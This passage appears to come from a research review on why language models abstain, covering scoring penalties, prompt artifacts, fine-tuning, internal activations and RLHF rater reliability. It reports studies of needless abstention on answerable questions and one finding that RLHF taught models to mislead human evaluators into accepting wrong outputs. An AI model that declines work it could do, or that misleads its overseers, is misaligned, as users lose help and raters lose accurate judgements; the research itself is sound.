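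Human judgement can therefore still play a part when raters are left out. A developer might reasonably ask users how many right answers they would give up to avoid one wrong one, and set λ from their replies. Users can answer this without knowing the facts the model is tested on, such as who Obama's children are.

Another option is to set the threshold for abstaining after training. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes training in which a model gives an answer and a numerical confidence. The reward combines a score for correctness with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence q and the result, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model's true chance of being right is p, the expected penalty is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is smallest when q = p, so the model does best to report p. Each user or company could then apply its own threshold to the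 reported number. This flexibility may reduce performance. In Mohamadi and colleagues' comparison on MATH, a model of this kind did as well as theirs when errors carried no penalty but worse when errors were penalised.

### Penalties that a model only reads about

Stating the penalty in the prompt and letting one model adapt to it would be simpler still. Kalai and colleagues recommend this for tests, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high, much as students do. They report in a 2026 paper that GPT-5-mini overtakes o4-mini even on accuracy once the instructions explain the scoring, because it can then adjust when it guesses.

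Other results are less encouraging. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models of the time, among them Gemini 2.5 Pro, that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points and that they could abstain. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. At a penalty of 100, a model that answers everything and gets 10% wrong loses an average of about nine points per question, while always abstaining would score zero. Newer models seem to do somewhat better. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that the four models in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 study abstained more as the stated threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, though, all four still scored worse than a model that always abstained.

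Abstaining more is also weak evidence that a model is following the rule. Moon tested 12 versions of four openly available models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, stating the threshold as the credit a model would get for abstaining. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added an instruction to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain", the figure rose to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but it fell by 0.8 percentage points with that instruction and by 5.5 points without it. Naming the option greatly increased abstention, as adding an "Unknown" option can, but changing the threshold had little effect.

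Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Without the added instruction, models declined at one threshold but answered at a stricter one on an average of 13.5% of questions, which makes no sense if their confidence stayed the same. Poor confidence estimates cannot fully explain this. In another test, Moon gave the models the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 1 means following the threshold exactly and 0 means ignoring it.

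Moon also describes similar findings from other studies. In RiskEval, abstention hardly changed as the stated penalty grew. In I-CALM, models responded far more to a reward for abstaining than to a penalty for errors. The two are interchangeable for anyone maximising expected score, so this suggests that the models were reacting to how the instructions described the scoring rather than using it to work out a threshold for abstaining.

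A defender of scoring rules can fairly reply that these experiments test instructions, whereas the proposal is to change the reward. Mohamadi and colleagues got large, orderly changes by training a separate model for each penalty. When they trained a single model with the penalty stated in its prompt, its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separate models.

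Moon's attempt to train one model to follow stated thresholds also had mixed results. After training on only two thresholds, 50% and 90%, the model answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should have led it to answer more. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made it answer 93% of questions at a threshold of 75%, up from about 5%.

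The alternative is to keep the threshold outside the model, as in the systems that write every answer and withhold the doubtful ones. Moon asked each model how likely its answer was to be right, corrected the estimates using questions with known answers, and let a program apply the threshold. The share of questions answered fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. But the correction did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many questions about obscure subjects, the program let through so many wrong answers at the 75% threshold that always abstaining would have scored better. A developer using such a rule would need to check it on the kinds of questions users ask.

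## Whether models abstain because they lack the answer

In Moon's experiments, telling models that they could abstain changed their behaviour far more than changing the threshold did. This resembles the survey result that people say "don't know" much more often when the question offers it. Each survey explanation of those extra answers has a counterpart for models. A model may abstain because it would probably get the question wrong or because it stopped reasoning too early, or it may abstain even though it has worked out the answer. Researchers can investigate which explanation applies by asking a model the same question with and without the option to abstain, since it does not remember the other attempt.

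### Adding "Unknown" to a true/false question

Ling, Liu and colleagues ran the equivalent of a split-ballot experiment on models in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised in 2026 with newer models). They gave 1,000 logic puzzles to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Each puzzle listed facts and a statement that those facts made either true or false. Half came from FLD, a set of artificial puzzles that take up to 20 steps, and half from FOLIO, whose puzzles are in ordinary language. One version let the model answer only "True" or "False", and the other added "Unknown" (or "Uncertain" in FOLIO).

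When the third option was available, the models chose it on 34.5% of the puzzles, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points, from about 79% to 60%. Moving the option within the list made little difference. Replacing it with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points. One model's output described choosing "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

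Ling and colleagues then made the models choose "True" or "False" on the puzzles where they had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. In a separate follow-up, the researchers asked the models why they had abstained. For 94.6–100% of the abstentions, the answer was that the puzzle was unanswerable, not that it was too difficult for the model. The researchers conclude that models partly imitate the form of abstention instead of expressing real uncertainty.

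The wording of the prompts weakens some of this evidence. With three options, the instructions asked whether the statement was true, false "or undetermined given the facts", even when the third option was labelled "Cerulean". A model could therefore work out what "Cerulean" meant. The result shows that the label hardly matters, but not that a meaningless extra option would attract abstentions by itself.

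The models' explanations are also less surprising than they look. In these puzzles "Unknown" means that the facts do not settle the statement, so a model that chose it had already labelled the puzzle unanswerable. That was a mistake in logic, which is different from withholding a known answer. In one FOLIO puzzle, someone called Jack is either a human or a phone, and the facts imply that he is human. GPT-5.4-nano had to judge the statement that he is an iPhone. It failed to work out that he must be human and answered "Uncertain", which was consistent with its reasoning. Without that option it answered "False", which was right, but perhaps only because "False" was the closest label to "not proved".

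### How many of the abstentions were needless?

With two options, the correction for guessing subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. By this calculation, which Ling and colleagues also make, a score of 66% means that the models had about 32% of the answers, so about a third of the abstentions were needless. The share varied from about 5% to 67% across the six pairings of model and puzzle set.

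Even a third may be too high. The follow-up told the model to pay more attention, said the puzzle could be solved, and let it try again with its earlier reasoning in view. This is closer to an interviewer pressing someone for an answer than to a survey that never offered "don't know". A model could also beat 50% without solving any puzzles. If the correct answer to two-thirds of the puzzles it had abstained on was "False", it would get 67% right by answering "False" whenever it found no proof.

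The original comparison points to a lower figure. Per 100 puzzles, the models abstained on 34.5 and gave 19.8 fewer right answers. If their other answers stayed the same, they had originally got about 57% of the puzzles they abstained on right, which would mean that they knew only about 15% of those answers. Wrong answers also fell from about 21 to 6 per 100, and accuracy on the puzzles they did answer rose from 79% to 91%. The option to abstain would improve their average score if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about 1.35 times the reward for a right one.

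One can also compare how often the models abstained with how often they had probably been guessing. A random guess on a true/false question is wrong half the time, so a model that got 20 of 100 questions wrong may have guessed on about 40.

| Model and puzzles | Right without "Unknown" | Estimated guesses | Chose "Unknown" when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 43% | 42.4% |
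| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 76% | 69.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 47% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 26% | 19.4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 32% | 22.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 24% | 15.4% |

In all six cases, the models abstained no more often than they seem to have guessed. Without the option to abstain, GPT-5.4-nano scored 62% on FLD, where coin tosses would earn 50%. That score suggests it was guessing on three-quarters of the puzzles, which would give it good reason to abstain on most of them. Ling and colleagues instead regard this case as the clearest evidence against real uncertainty, because the model abstained on more puzzles than it had answered correctly without the option. The estimate of guessing treats every wrong answer as a failed guess, but some were probably errors of reasoning. Similar totals of guesses and abstentions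 also don't show that the models abstained on the puzzles where they would have guessed.

Multiple-choice questions provide better evidence that abstaining depends on more than whether a model lacks the answer. Ling and colleagues added "Unknown" as a fifth option to questions on science, medicine, general knowledge and logic. Accuracy fell by only 1.2 points on average, and no model chose "Unknown" on more than 7.4% of the questions in any set. The models had little reason to choose it on the easy sets, where they rarely went wrong. But on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right without the option and chose "Unknown" on just 5.6% with it. Random guesses among four options are wrong three times in four, so its 49.4% error rate without the option means it had probably guessed on about 66% of the questions.

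The same model therefore abstained nearly as often as it guessed on one kind of question and almost never on another. Relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C changed little, so the letters do not explain the difference. The instructions might explain it, because the ones for multiple-choice questions did not mention undetermined answers. The exact percentages may not hold for the public versions of these models. A partner company ran the models on its own servers, and according to a note in the paper, this made their performance very different.

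### Where in the model the abstention arises

Ling and colleagues also argue that the models reach the right answer and then override it at the end. To test this, they had a separate language model judge which answer each piece of written reasoning supported. The judge failed to find the right answer in 34.4% of the reasoning without the "Unknown" option and in 37.0% with it, so the option had little effect on the reasoning overall. But on the puzzles where the models abstained, the reasoning supported the right answer in 40.6% of cases and the opposite answer in 37.4%. This nearly even split is poor evidence that the models had found the answer.

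The researchers also examined the layers of Olmo-3-7B, an openly available model. A language model processes text through successive layers, and researchers can estimate which word scores highest at each layer. Offering "Unknown" as an answer raised that word's score mainly in the last eight of 33 layers. The researchers acknowledge that this shows where the model shifts towards "Unknown" but does not show that earlier layers held the right answer.

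Comparing versions of the same model is more informative. On a logarithmic scale, the rise was three times as large in a version of Olmo fine-tuned on example replies as in one that had only learned to continue text. It was almost absent in a version trained directly by reinforcement learning. The smaller Gemma 4 models also abstained more after instruction tuning. On FLD, their needless abstention rose by 0.8 to 1.5 points for every point of accuracy they gained. This difference nearly disappeared in the two largest models. How readily a model chooses the option therefore depends partly on the examples it has learned from, at least when the model is small.

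In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable and unanswerable questions. Just before a model began its reply, they compared its highest score for a word that would start an answer with its highest score for a word that would start an abstention. The models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions and towards abstaining on 32% of the answerable ones. The parts of the model that favoured answering acted mostly in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision.

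A small program that read the activity of these parts cut needless abstentions from 32% to 12.7% and chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12.2 percentage points more often. The models therefore contained usable information that their replies did not reflect. This gives some support to the view that an "I don't know" hides something, though here the hidden information was about whether the question could be answered rather than the answer itself.

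### When abstention follows confidence

Other evidence suggests that a model's confidence does affect whether it abstains. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Kumaran, Daw and colleagues first asked four models 1,000 factual questions, each with four options and no way to abstain. They measured confidence as the probability a model gave to its chosen answer, rescaled to match how often the model was right. They then asked the same questions with an option to abstain. They told the models that some questions might have no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question did have a correct option.

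GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, more often when it had been less confident in the earlier round. Raising confidence by 10 percentage points lowered the chance of abstention by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77% confidence. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's general difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant information. This fits the threshold model that Graham applied to survey respondents.

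To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers recorded the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B, on 25 questions it answered with high confidence and 25 it answered with low confidence. They then added or subtracted the average difference between the two sets while the model processed 500 questions. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without this change, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They attribute about two-thirds of the effect to a shift in confidence from the abstention option to the real answers, and about a quarter to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

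This is strong evidence that the internal activity they changed affects abstention, but it is less clear that the activity represents confidence in being right. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so changing the activity based on that gap might directly change the model's inclination to abstain.

Kumaran and colleagues also told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, unlike many models that were only told about penalties, but it was too cautious. When it was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer once the threshold reached about 46%. Gemma barely responded to the instructions until the researchers tried 20 rewordings and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%.

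A model can abstain because its confidence is low and still have the right answer. Letting GPT-4o abstain raised its accuracy on the questions it answered only from 63.7% to 69.1%. If the option to abstain didn't change which of the real answers it would choose, it would have got about 60% of the abstained questions right. For Gemma, the researchers found no sign that abstention reflected knowledge of whether the answer was right beyond what the confidence measures captured.

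These results are compatible with those of Ling and colleagues, because the instructions can affect how readily a model abstains overall while confidence affects which questions it abstains on. The models also distinguished between the logic puzzles to some extent, choosing "Unknown" on 85.1% of a separate set that were undetermined, compared with 34.5% of those that had an answer. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model knows little, but differences in abstention between questions asked in the same way are more informative.

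### What fine-tuning on "I don't know" teaches

Developers have often taught abstention by fine-tuning a model on example replies. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer each training question once. They then trained it on the right answers, adding "I am sure" where the model had been correct and "I am unsure" where it had been wrong. The training improved the model's confidence estimates on a set of questions unlike those it had trained on, and the researchers called refusal a "meta-skill" that carries over between tasks.

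In *Alignment for Honesty*, Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) had the model answer each question several times. In one version of their method, they counted a question as known if enough of the answers were right. They trained the model to respond to the remaining questions with a stock apology for being unable to provide an answer. According to *Abstain-R1*, methods like these can teach generic refusals, which is why its reward also depended on whether the model identified what was missing.

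Both methods from 2023 judge whether a model knows something by whether it answers correctly. A lucky guess can make a model seem to know the answer, though repeated attempts reduce that problem. A harder problem is that fine-tuning only makes the example reply more probable after that question. It does not require the model to use its own confidence, so the model can learn to say "I don't know" from any feature of the question that predicts that reply.

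Suppose the training set contains 100 questions about charitable foundations, 90 of which the model had got wrong, and 100 about presidents' families, 10 of which it had got wrong. A model that declines every question about a foundation and answers every question about a family will match 180 of the 200 examples. It will decline questions about foundations that it could have answered. A developer could detect this by testing the model on questions about foundations that it can answer and questions about families that it cannot.

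Training of this kind has often caused needless abstention. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* (2024) reports that fine-tuning raised the share of truthful replies from 66.93% to 74.75% but made the model answer fewer of the questions it knew. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, found a similar trade-off with questions about the computer game Minecraft, for which models could consult older documents. Trust-Align 3B, a model fine-tuned to abstain, said it lacked the answer to 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) tries to reduce both kinds of error by basing the training examples on the model's internal beliefs.

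Fine-tuning can also remove abstention without giving the model any of the missing answers. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) taught new facts to two models that had tended to admit ignorance, then asked them unrelated questions they could not answer. After ordinary fine-tuning of all their parameters, the models never abstained. When one fine-tuned version was asked whose death Kevin Farrell had announced in April 2025, it answered "Ringo Starr's"; the correct answer was the Pope's. R-Tuning did little to prevent this, and human judges accepted at most 19% of the replies as suitable abstentions. The figure was at least 95% with the researchers' own method, which changes fewer parameters and trains the model to keep its old behaviour on questions about invented names. If ignorance alone caused abstention, learning unrelated facts should not have stopped it.

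Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how examples shape abstention. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, they estimated which fine-tuning examples most affected abstention on unanswerable questions in four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They then changed 2.5% of the examples and repeated the training. Replacing the replies in those examples with abstentions made the models abstain more, and replacing them with answers made the models abstain less. Deleting the same examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects. Rewriting a few replies could therefore change abstention even though the researchers chose the examples for their influence, without testing what the models knew.

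The models learned to refuse selectively. The gains were largest on the two kinds of question the researchers had targeted, those with no known answer and those based on a false premise, and much smaller on subjective questions and those that left out necessary context. This suggests that the training taught models to recognise certain kinds of question, and not just to repeat a stock phrase, but did not teach them to recognise the limits of their own knowledge. A model might learn that nobody can say when AI will take over the world and still not recognise that it cannot name Barack Obama's children.

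### Whether anything in a model resembles avoiding effort

Some needless abstentions look like satisficing. One FLD puzzle asked whether a character, Kendra, is "presidential". When GPT-5.4-nano could answer only "True" or "False", it linked five of the listed facts and proved that she is. With "Unknown" available, it looked for a single fact that stated what it needed, found none, and abstained. Models also abstained more on puzzles that needed more steps, as satisficing theory predicts for harder tasks. But models are also more likely to fail to solve longer puzzles, so, as in surveys, the extra abstentions could come from satisficing or from lacking the answer.

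A person may cut thinking short because it is tiring or dull, and training that favours short replies could produce a similar habit in a model. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often left out parts of a request and ignored instructions about length, although they wrote longer replies when asked for detail. The paper suggests that developers had penalised long answers. "I don't know" is a very short reply, so such a penalty could encourage abstention even if the model does not find reasoning burdensome.

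If a model abstains to avoid effort, more reasoning should turn its abstentions into right answers. Thakur and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in 13 models and asked them, without giving them documents to consult, about Minecraft features added after the date of the documents in their test. Reasoning significantly reduced acknowledgements of ignorance in eight models, by 14 percentage points on average, and significantly increased them in none. But many of the lost abstentions became false claims that the feature did not exist. A developer therefore has to check whether the extra answers are right before concluding that the model had been avoiding effort.

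The comparison with satisficing also leaves out motivation, which a survey researcher can vary during an interview. Training rewards can shape how much a model reasons, but they have already had their effect by the time a user asks a question.

Ling and colleagues came closest to motivating a model when they prompted it to pay more attention, but they also removed the "Unknown" option and had it answer again. To isolate the effect of the encouragement, a test would keep that option, start each attempt in a new conversation and vary only the encouragement.

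## Whether raters' choices about abstentions record a judgement

Raters' choices in RLHF, like fine-tuning examples, affect how often a model abstains. To judge between "Jenna and Barbara" and "I don't know", a rater needs to know whether the names are right. A rater who does not know and does not check can still pick one, and nobody can tell from the label whether the rater knew or checked.

### What it takes to check an answer

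An error in a reply is much harder to spot than an "I don't know". Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked online workers to mark ten kinds of error in replies from the language models of the time. Agreement between workers who judged the same replies was 0.94 on whether a reply refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether it contained a factual error, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers attribute the gap to the extra effort of checking facts.

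A separate group of workers rated the same replies for overall quality. Refusals lowered those ratings more than any other kind of error, and factual errors lowered them much less. The tasks were summarising news, describing products and writing how-to guides, all of which the models could attempt, so most refusals probably deserved a low rating. The result doesn't show that raters would mark down a justified "I don't know". It does suggest that overall ratings give little weight to factual errors, because raters either miss them or don't mind them much.

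In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 people to judge, using online research, whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The participants checked about 25 sentences an hour, and 75.1% of their verdicts matched the reference labels. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence, from five or six people on average, raised this only to 80.6%. If everyone had made mistakes independently and all the sentences had been equally hard, a majority of five would have been right about 90% of the time. People therefore tended to go wrong on the same sentences, and adding more raters does little to correct such errors.

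Ordinary preference labelling usually allows less time. For *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) paid 300 people $3 each to complete a tutorial and compare ten pairs of replies. Each pair totalled about 270 words. Participants spent roughly a third of a second per word, or about a minute and a half per pair, which is less time than Jain and colleagues' participants needed to check one sentence.

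### What raters go by when they don't check

To record which parts of the replies participants read, De Langis and colleagues blurred the text on the screen so that participants had to move the mouse over words to read them. Participants often skipped the ends of replies, missing about 22 words on average in the reply they rejected and 16 in the one they chose. They went back to the chosen reply in 38% of comparisons and to the rejected one in 25%, which looks more like confirming a decision than testing it. A rater who skips the end of a long answer could miss its only error, whereas "I don't know" has no ending to skip.

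Skipping text is not always careless, since a rater may stop reading because a reply is plainly bad. Participants who read fewer of the words did not disagree with one another more often. The mouse record also doesn't capture whether someone looked up a fact in another window. Still, participants agreed only modestly about which reply was more helpful: their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

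Raters can judge a reply's accuracy by its tone instead of checking its facts. Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models write either assertively or cautiously, then compared the errors workers marked with those the researchers found when they carefully checked 300 examples. Workers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive replies. By the researchers' count, cautious replies contained fewer factual errors than normal ones, partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the workers thought they contained more. The researchers' own marks are imperfect because they knew what they were testing, but this reversal is hard to explain if the workers were checking facts.

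General impressions also affected the workers' verdicts on facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a reply that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers rated it lower than the reply to the actual prompt more than 97% of the time, so nearly all were paying attention. But they also marked the swapped replies as less factual, although their instructions were to judge facts regardless of the prompt. A rater can therefore pass an attention check and still judge accuracy by whether a reply seems good.

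Whether a rater's choice records a judgement depends partly on how well the rater knows the subject. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked the facts in a sample of chatbot conversations and found errors in nine of the twelve replies that made factual claims. Two users picked the option with the most mistakes, while an expert on Italian comics questioned the chatbot until it made something up. These numbers are tiny, but most of the errors were ones a non-expert would accept, such as slightly wrong figures and invented books attributed to real authors.

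Raters who try to check a model's answers may fail even more often as training continues. In Wen, Zhong and colleagues' *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had 3 to 10 minutes to judge whether a model's output was correct. RLHF increased how often they accepted incorrect outputs, by 24.1% on questions about long texts and 18.3% on programming problems, but did not make the model better at either task.

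There is less evidence that reply order or tiredness, two well-known problems in surveys, affects raters. De Langis and colleagues found no tendency to favour the reply in either position. Order does affect some language models used in place of human raters, according to *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), but developers can balance this out by randomising which reply comes first. On tiredness, *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that label quality declined over long sessions, and declined less with the labelling format it proposes. There were only five raters per format, so the support for either claim is weak. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* suggests that strain from shared working conditions could push many raters' choices in the same direction, so that averaging would not remove the bias. The paper offers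 this as a hypothesis to test, and notes that most public evidence of strain comes from people who label harmful content rather than compare replies.

### How a confident reply can hide a rater's ignorance

A rater who doesn't know the names of Obama's children might notice this and look them up, but may be less likely to do so after reading a confident answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. Some could also consult an AI model, and the researchers had chosen questions that this model almost always got wrong.

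In the first experiment, the 314 participants declined 36% of the questions when they had no access to AI and 6% when they did. In the second, the 310 participants declined 44% and 3%. A later experiment was closer to a rater's situation, because participants saw the AI's answer whether or not they wanted it. Without money at stake, they declined 35% of the questions when they saw no AI answer and 1% when they saw one.

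In an experiment that asked about confidence, the advice also raised average confidence from about 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale, while the share of questions answered correctly fell from 28% to 10%. Some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right.

Another group in that experiment gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. With AI advice available, they answered 17% of the questions correctly and declined 2%, so they lost about 6 cents per question and would have done better to decline every time. A follow-up repeated the payment rule before every question. There, the payments raised the share of questions that people with AI advice declined from 2% to 8%, still far below the 41% among people who had the same incentives but no advice.

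These participants were answering questions themselves, whereas a rater compares two replies, and seeing "I don't know" beside an answer may remind the rater that the answer could be wrong. The researchers also deliberately made the advice unreliable, and have not tested whether people would respond the same way to an AI that was usually right, whose answers it would often be sensible to accept. The experiments are good evidence that people can lose their sense of not knowing when they read an answer, but they don't show which reply a rater would choose.

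Jain and colleagues gave fact-checkers an AI assistant and found that they relied on it too much when it displayed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, but not when it displayed only search results and quotations. A rater who compares two replies without looking anything up has only the verdict, which is the answer itself.

### Asking raters the same question again

Researchers can test raters the way Converse tested survey respondents, by repeating the question. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. Their choices were least stable when they had first marked the preferred reply as only "slightly better". If every choice either reflected a fixed preference or was a coin toss, 68% would imply that about 36% of the choices reflected a fixed preference. The figure is rough because there were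 so few raters, and the comparisons concerned how well a model used stored information about the user, not whether it should abstain.

Ghafouri and colleagues explain more fully what such changes may mean by dividing raters' responses into four kinds. The last column of the table shows how these categories apply to a choice between the wrong names and "I don't know".

| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Possible example |
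|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | The rater has no idea who is right and clicks one reply to move on |
| Constructed preference | A view put together on the spot from whatever stands out | The rater notices that one reply gives two names and decides it is more helpful |
| Measurement artifact | A misunderstanding or a fault in the task | The rater misreads the question as being about George W. Bush |
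| Genuine preference | A real view, though perhaps not a firm one | The rater looks up the names and thinks a wrong answer is worse than none |

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for these kinds in two existing collections of ratings on 100-point scales. In one, PRISM, people had rated chatbot replies, some of them scoring the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical reply differed by at least 15 points. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

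Eight of the 44 cases involved factual questions, and the researchers classed seven of those as non-attitudes. In one, a rater twice scored an accurate explanation of whether people may bury a geocache (a container hidden for others to find), giving it 89 and 15. The case closest to an abstention was a chatbot's reply that it had no strong opinion on whether Kanye West was a good role model. One person scored it 87 and then 54. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that the reply seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. A rater could similarly see "I don't know" as honest on one occasion and unhelpful on another.

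The classification involves much interpretation. The researchers called a response a non-attitude largely when they could not think of a preference that anyone might hold about the content, so changed scores for greetings were almost guaranteed to count as non-attitudes. A rater who scored a greeting 10 and then 100 may also have been careless, as satisficing theory would predict. Because the researchers chose the 44 cases for their inconsistency, the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

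In the second collection, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers compared the scores each person gave to differently worded versions of the same request, and 16.7% of those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

In PluriHarms, such inconsistency did not average out. The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points lower, on average, than the more consistent half. Removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The paper's summary describes the 13.2 points as the effect of removing those raters, but its analysis gives the figure as the gap between the two halves. If both halves had equal weight in the overall average, removing the less consistent one would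 raise that average by about 6.6 points.

The changed verdicts are not necessarily better, because a rater who scores every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting raters in this way would improve a reward model. They also studied ratings of harmfulness, not abstentions. How harmful a prompt is depends heavily on values, whereas the choice between an answer and "I don't know" depends first on a fact the rater could look up. Their results show that rating data can contain many responses with no stable view behind them, but not how often this happens when one reply is an abstention.

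*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) gives a reason to distrust raters' explanations of their choices, though asking for them may seem a simpler test. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI replies and then justified each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected reply as the one chosen. Participants missed 91% of these 200 swaps. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's name to Venus, the "morning star". When shown the other reply, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

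If people can give a fluent reason for a choice they did not make, a fluent reason is poor evidence that they checked the facts. The original choices may still have recorded a judgement, because participants made them before the swap and could not see the two replies side by side when they explained their reasons.

### A worked illustration: raters who check and raters who don't

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how raters who choose without checking could affect the reward for abstaining. It adapts a model from *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which assumes that a rater either considers a comparison carefully or chooses at random. The version here replaces the random choice with a general leaning, because raters who don't check may still favour one type of reply.

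Suppose a share s of raters check the answer, and the answer is right with probability p. Those who check prefer a right answer to "I don't know", and "I don't know" to a wrong answer. Those who don't check prefer the answer with probability q, whether or not it is right. The probability that "I don't know" wins is then:

P(abstention wins) = s(1 − p) + (1 − s)(1 − q)

Suppose 30% of raters check the answer, the others choose it over "I don't know" 80% of the time, and it has a 20% chance of being right. Raters then prefer abstention with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The reward model will therefore score answers to such questions above "I don't know", even though four in five of them are wrong. If raters who don't check still choose the answer 80% of the time, more than 37.5% of raters must check for abstention to win a majority, even when every answer is wrong.

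Raters who don't check answers can also lead the reward model to favour needless abstention. If they distrust confident answers and choose them only 30% of the time, abstention wins with probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.52 even when the answer has a 90% chance of being right. The table shows how low an answer's chance of being right must be before "I don't know" wins most comparisons.

| Share of raters who check | Others choose the answer 80% of the time | Others choose it 50% of the time | Others choose it 30% of the time |
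|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Never wins | Below 50% | Below 97% |
| 50% | Below 20% | Below 50% | Below 70% |
| 70% | Below 37% | Below 50% | Below 59% |
| 90% | Below 47% | Below 50% | Below 52% |

The middle column shows the case where raters who don't check choose at random. Their choices shrink the winning reply's margin but never change which reply wins most often. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.2, "I don't know" would win 59% of comparisons, compared with 80% if everyone checked. On these assumptions, raters who choose at random do less damage than raters who consistently lean one way.

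A real reward model may not be so neutral when raters choose at random. Wu trained reward models after swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a growing share of comparisons. The correlation between a reply's score and its length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half the labels were swapped, which leaves no information about preferences. If the same happened with abstentions, "I don't know" could score badly simply because it is short.

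The calculation also assumes that raters who check are always right. If they were right only 75% of the time, close to the average in Jain and colleagues' study, and the other raters chose the answer 80% of the time, more than about 55% of raters would have to check before raters overall chose abstentions more often than answers, even if every answer were wrong.

The most important assumption is that the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones, so it gives all answers to similar questions the same score. A better reward model could learn separately from comparisons with right answers and comparisons with wrong ones. With s = 0.3 and q = 0.8, "I don't know" wins 14% of comparisons with right answers and 44% with wrong ones, so this reward model would still score wrong answers slightly above "I don't know". If half the raters checked, the figures would be 10% and 60%, and wrong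 answers would score below "I don't know". An AI model would then score higher on average by answering whenever its chance of being right exceeded about 16%, according to the earlier formula for the threshold implied by a reward model's scores.

Consistency tests would miss the raters who matter most here, those who always prefer an answer to "I don't know". These raters will make the same choice every time without checking a fact, whereas raters who choose at random will repeat an earlier choice only half the time. Always choosing the answer may express a genuine preference for replies that attempt one, but it doesn't show whether the answer was right.

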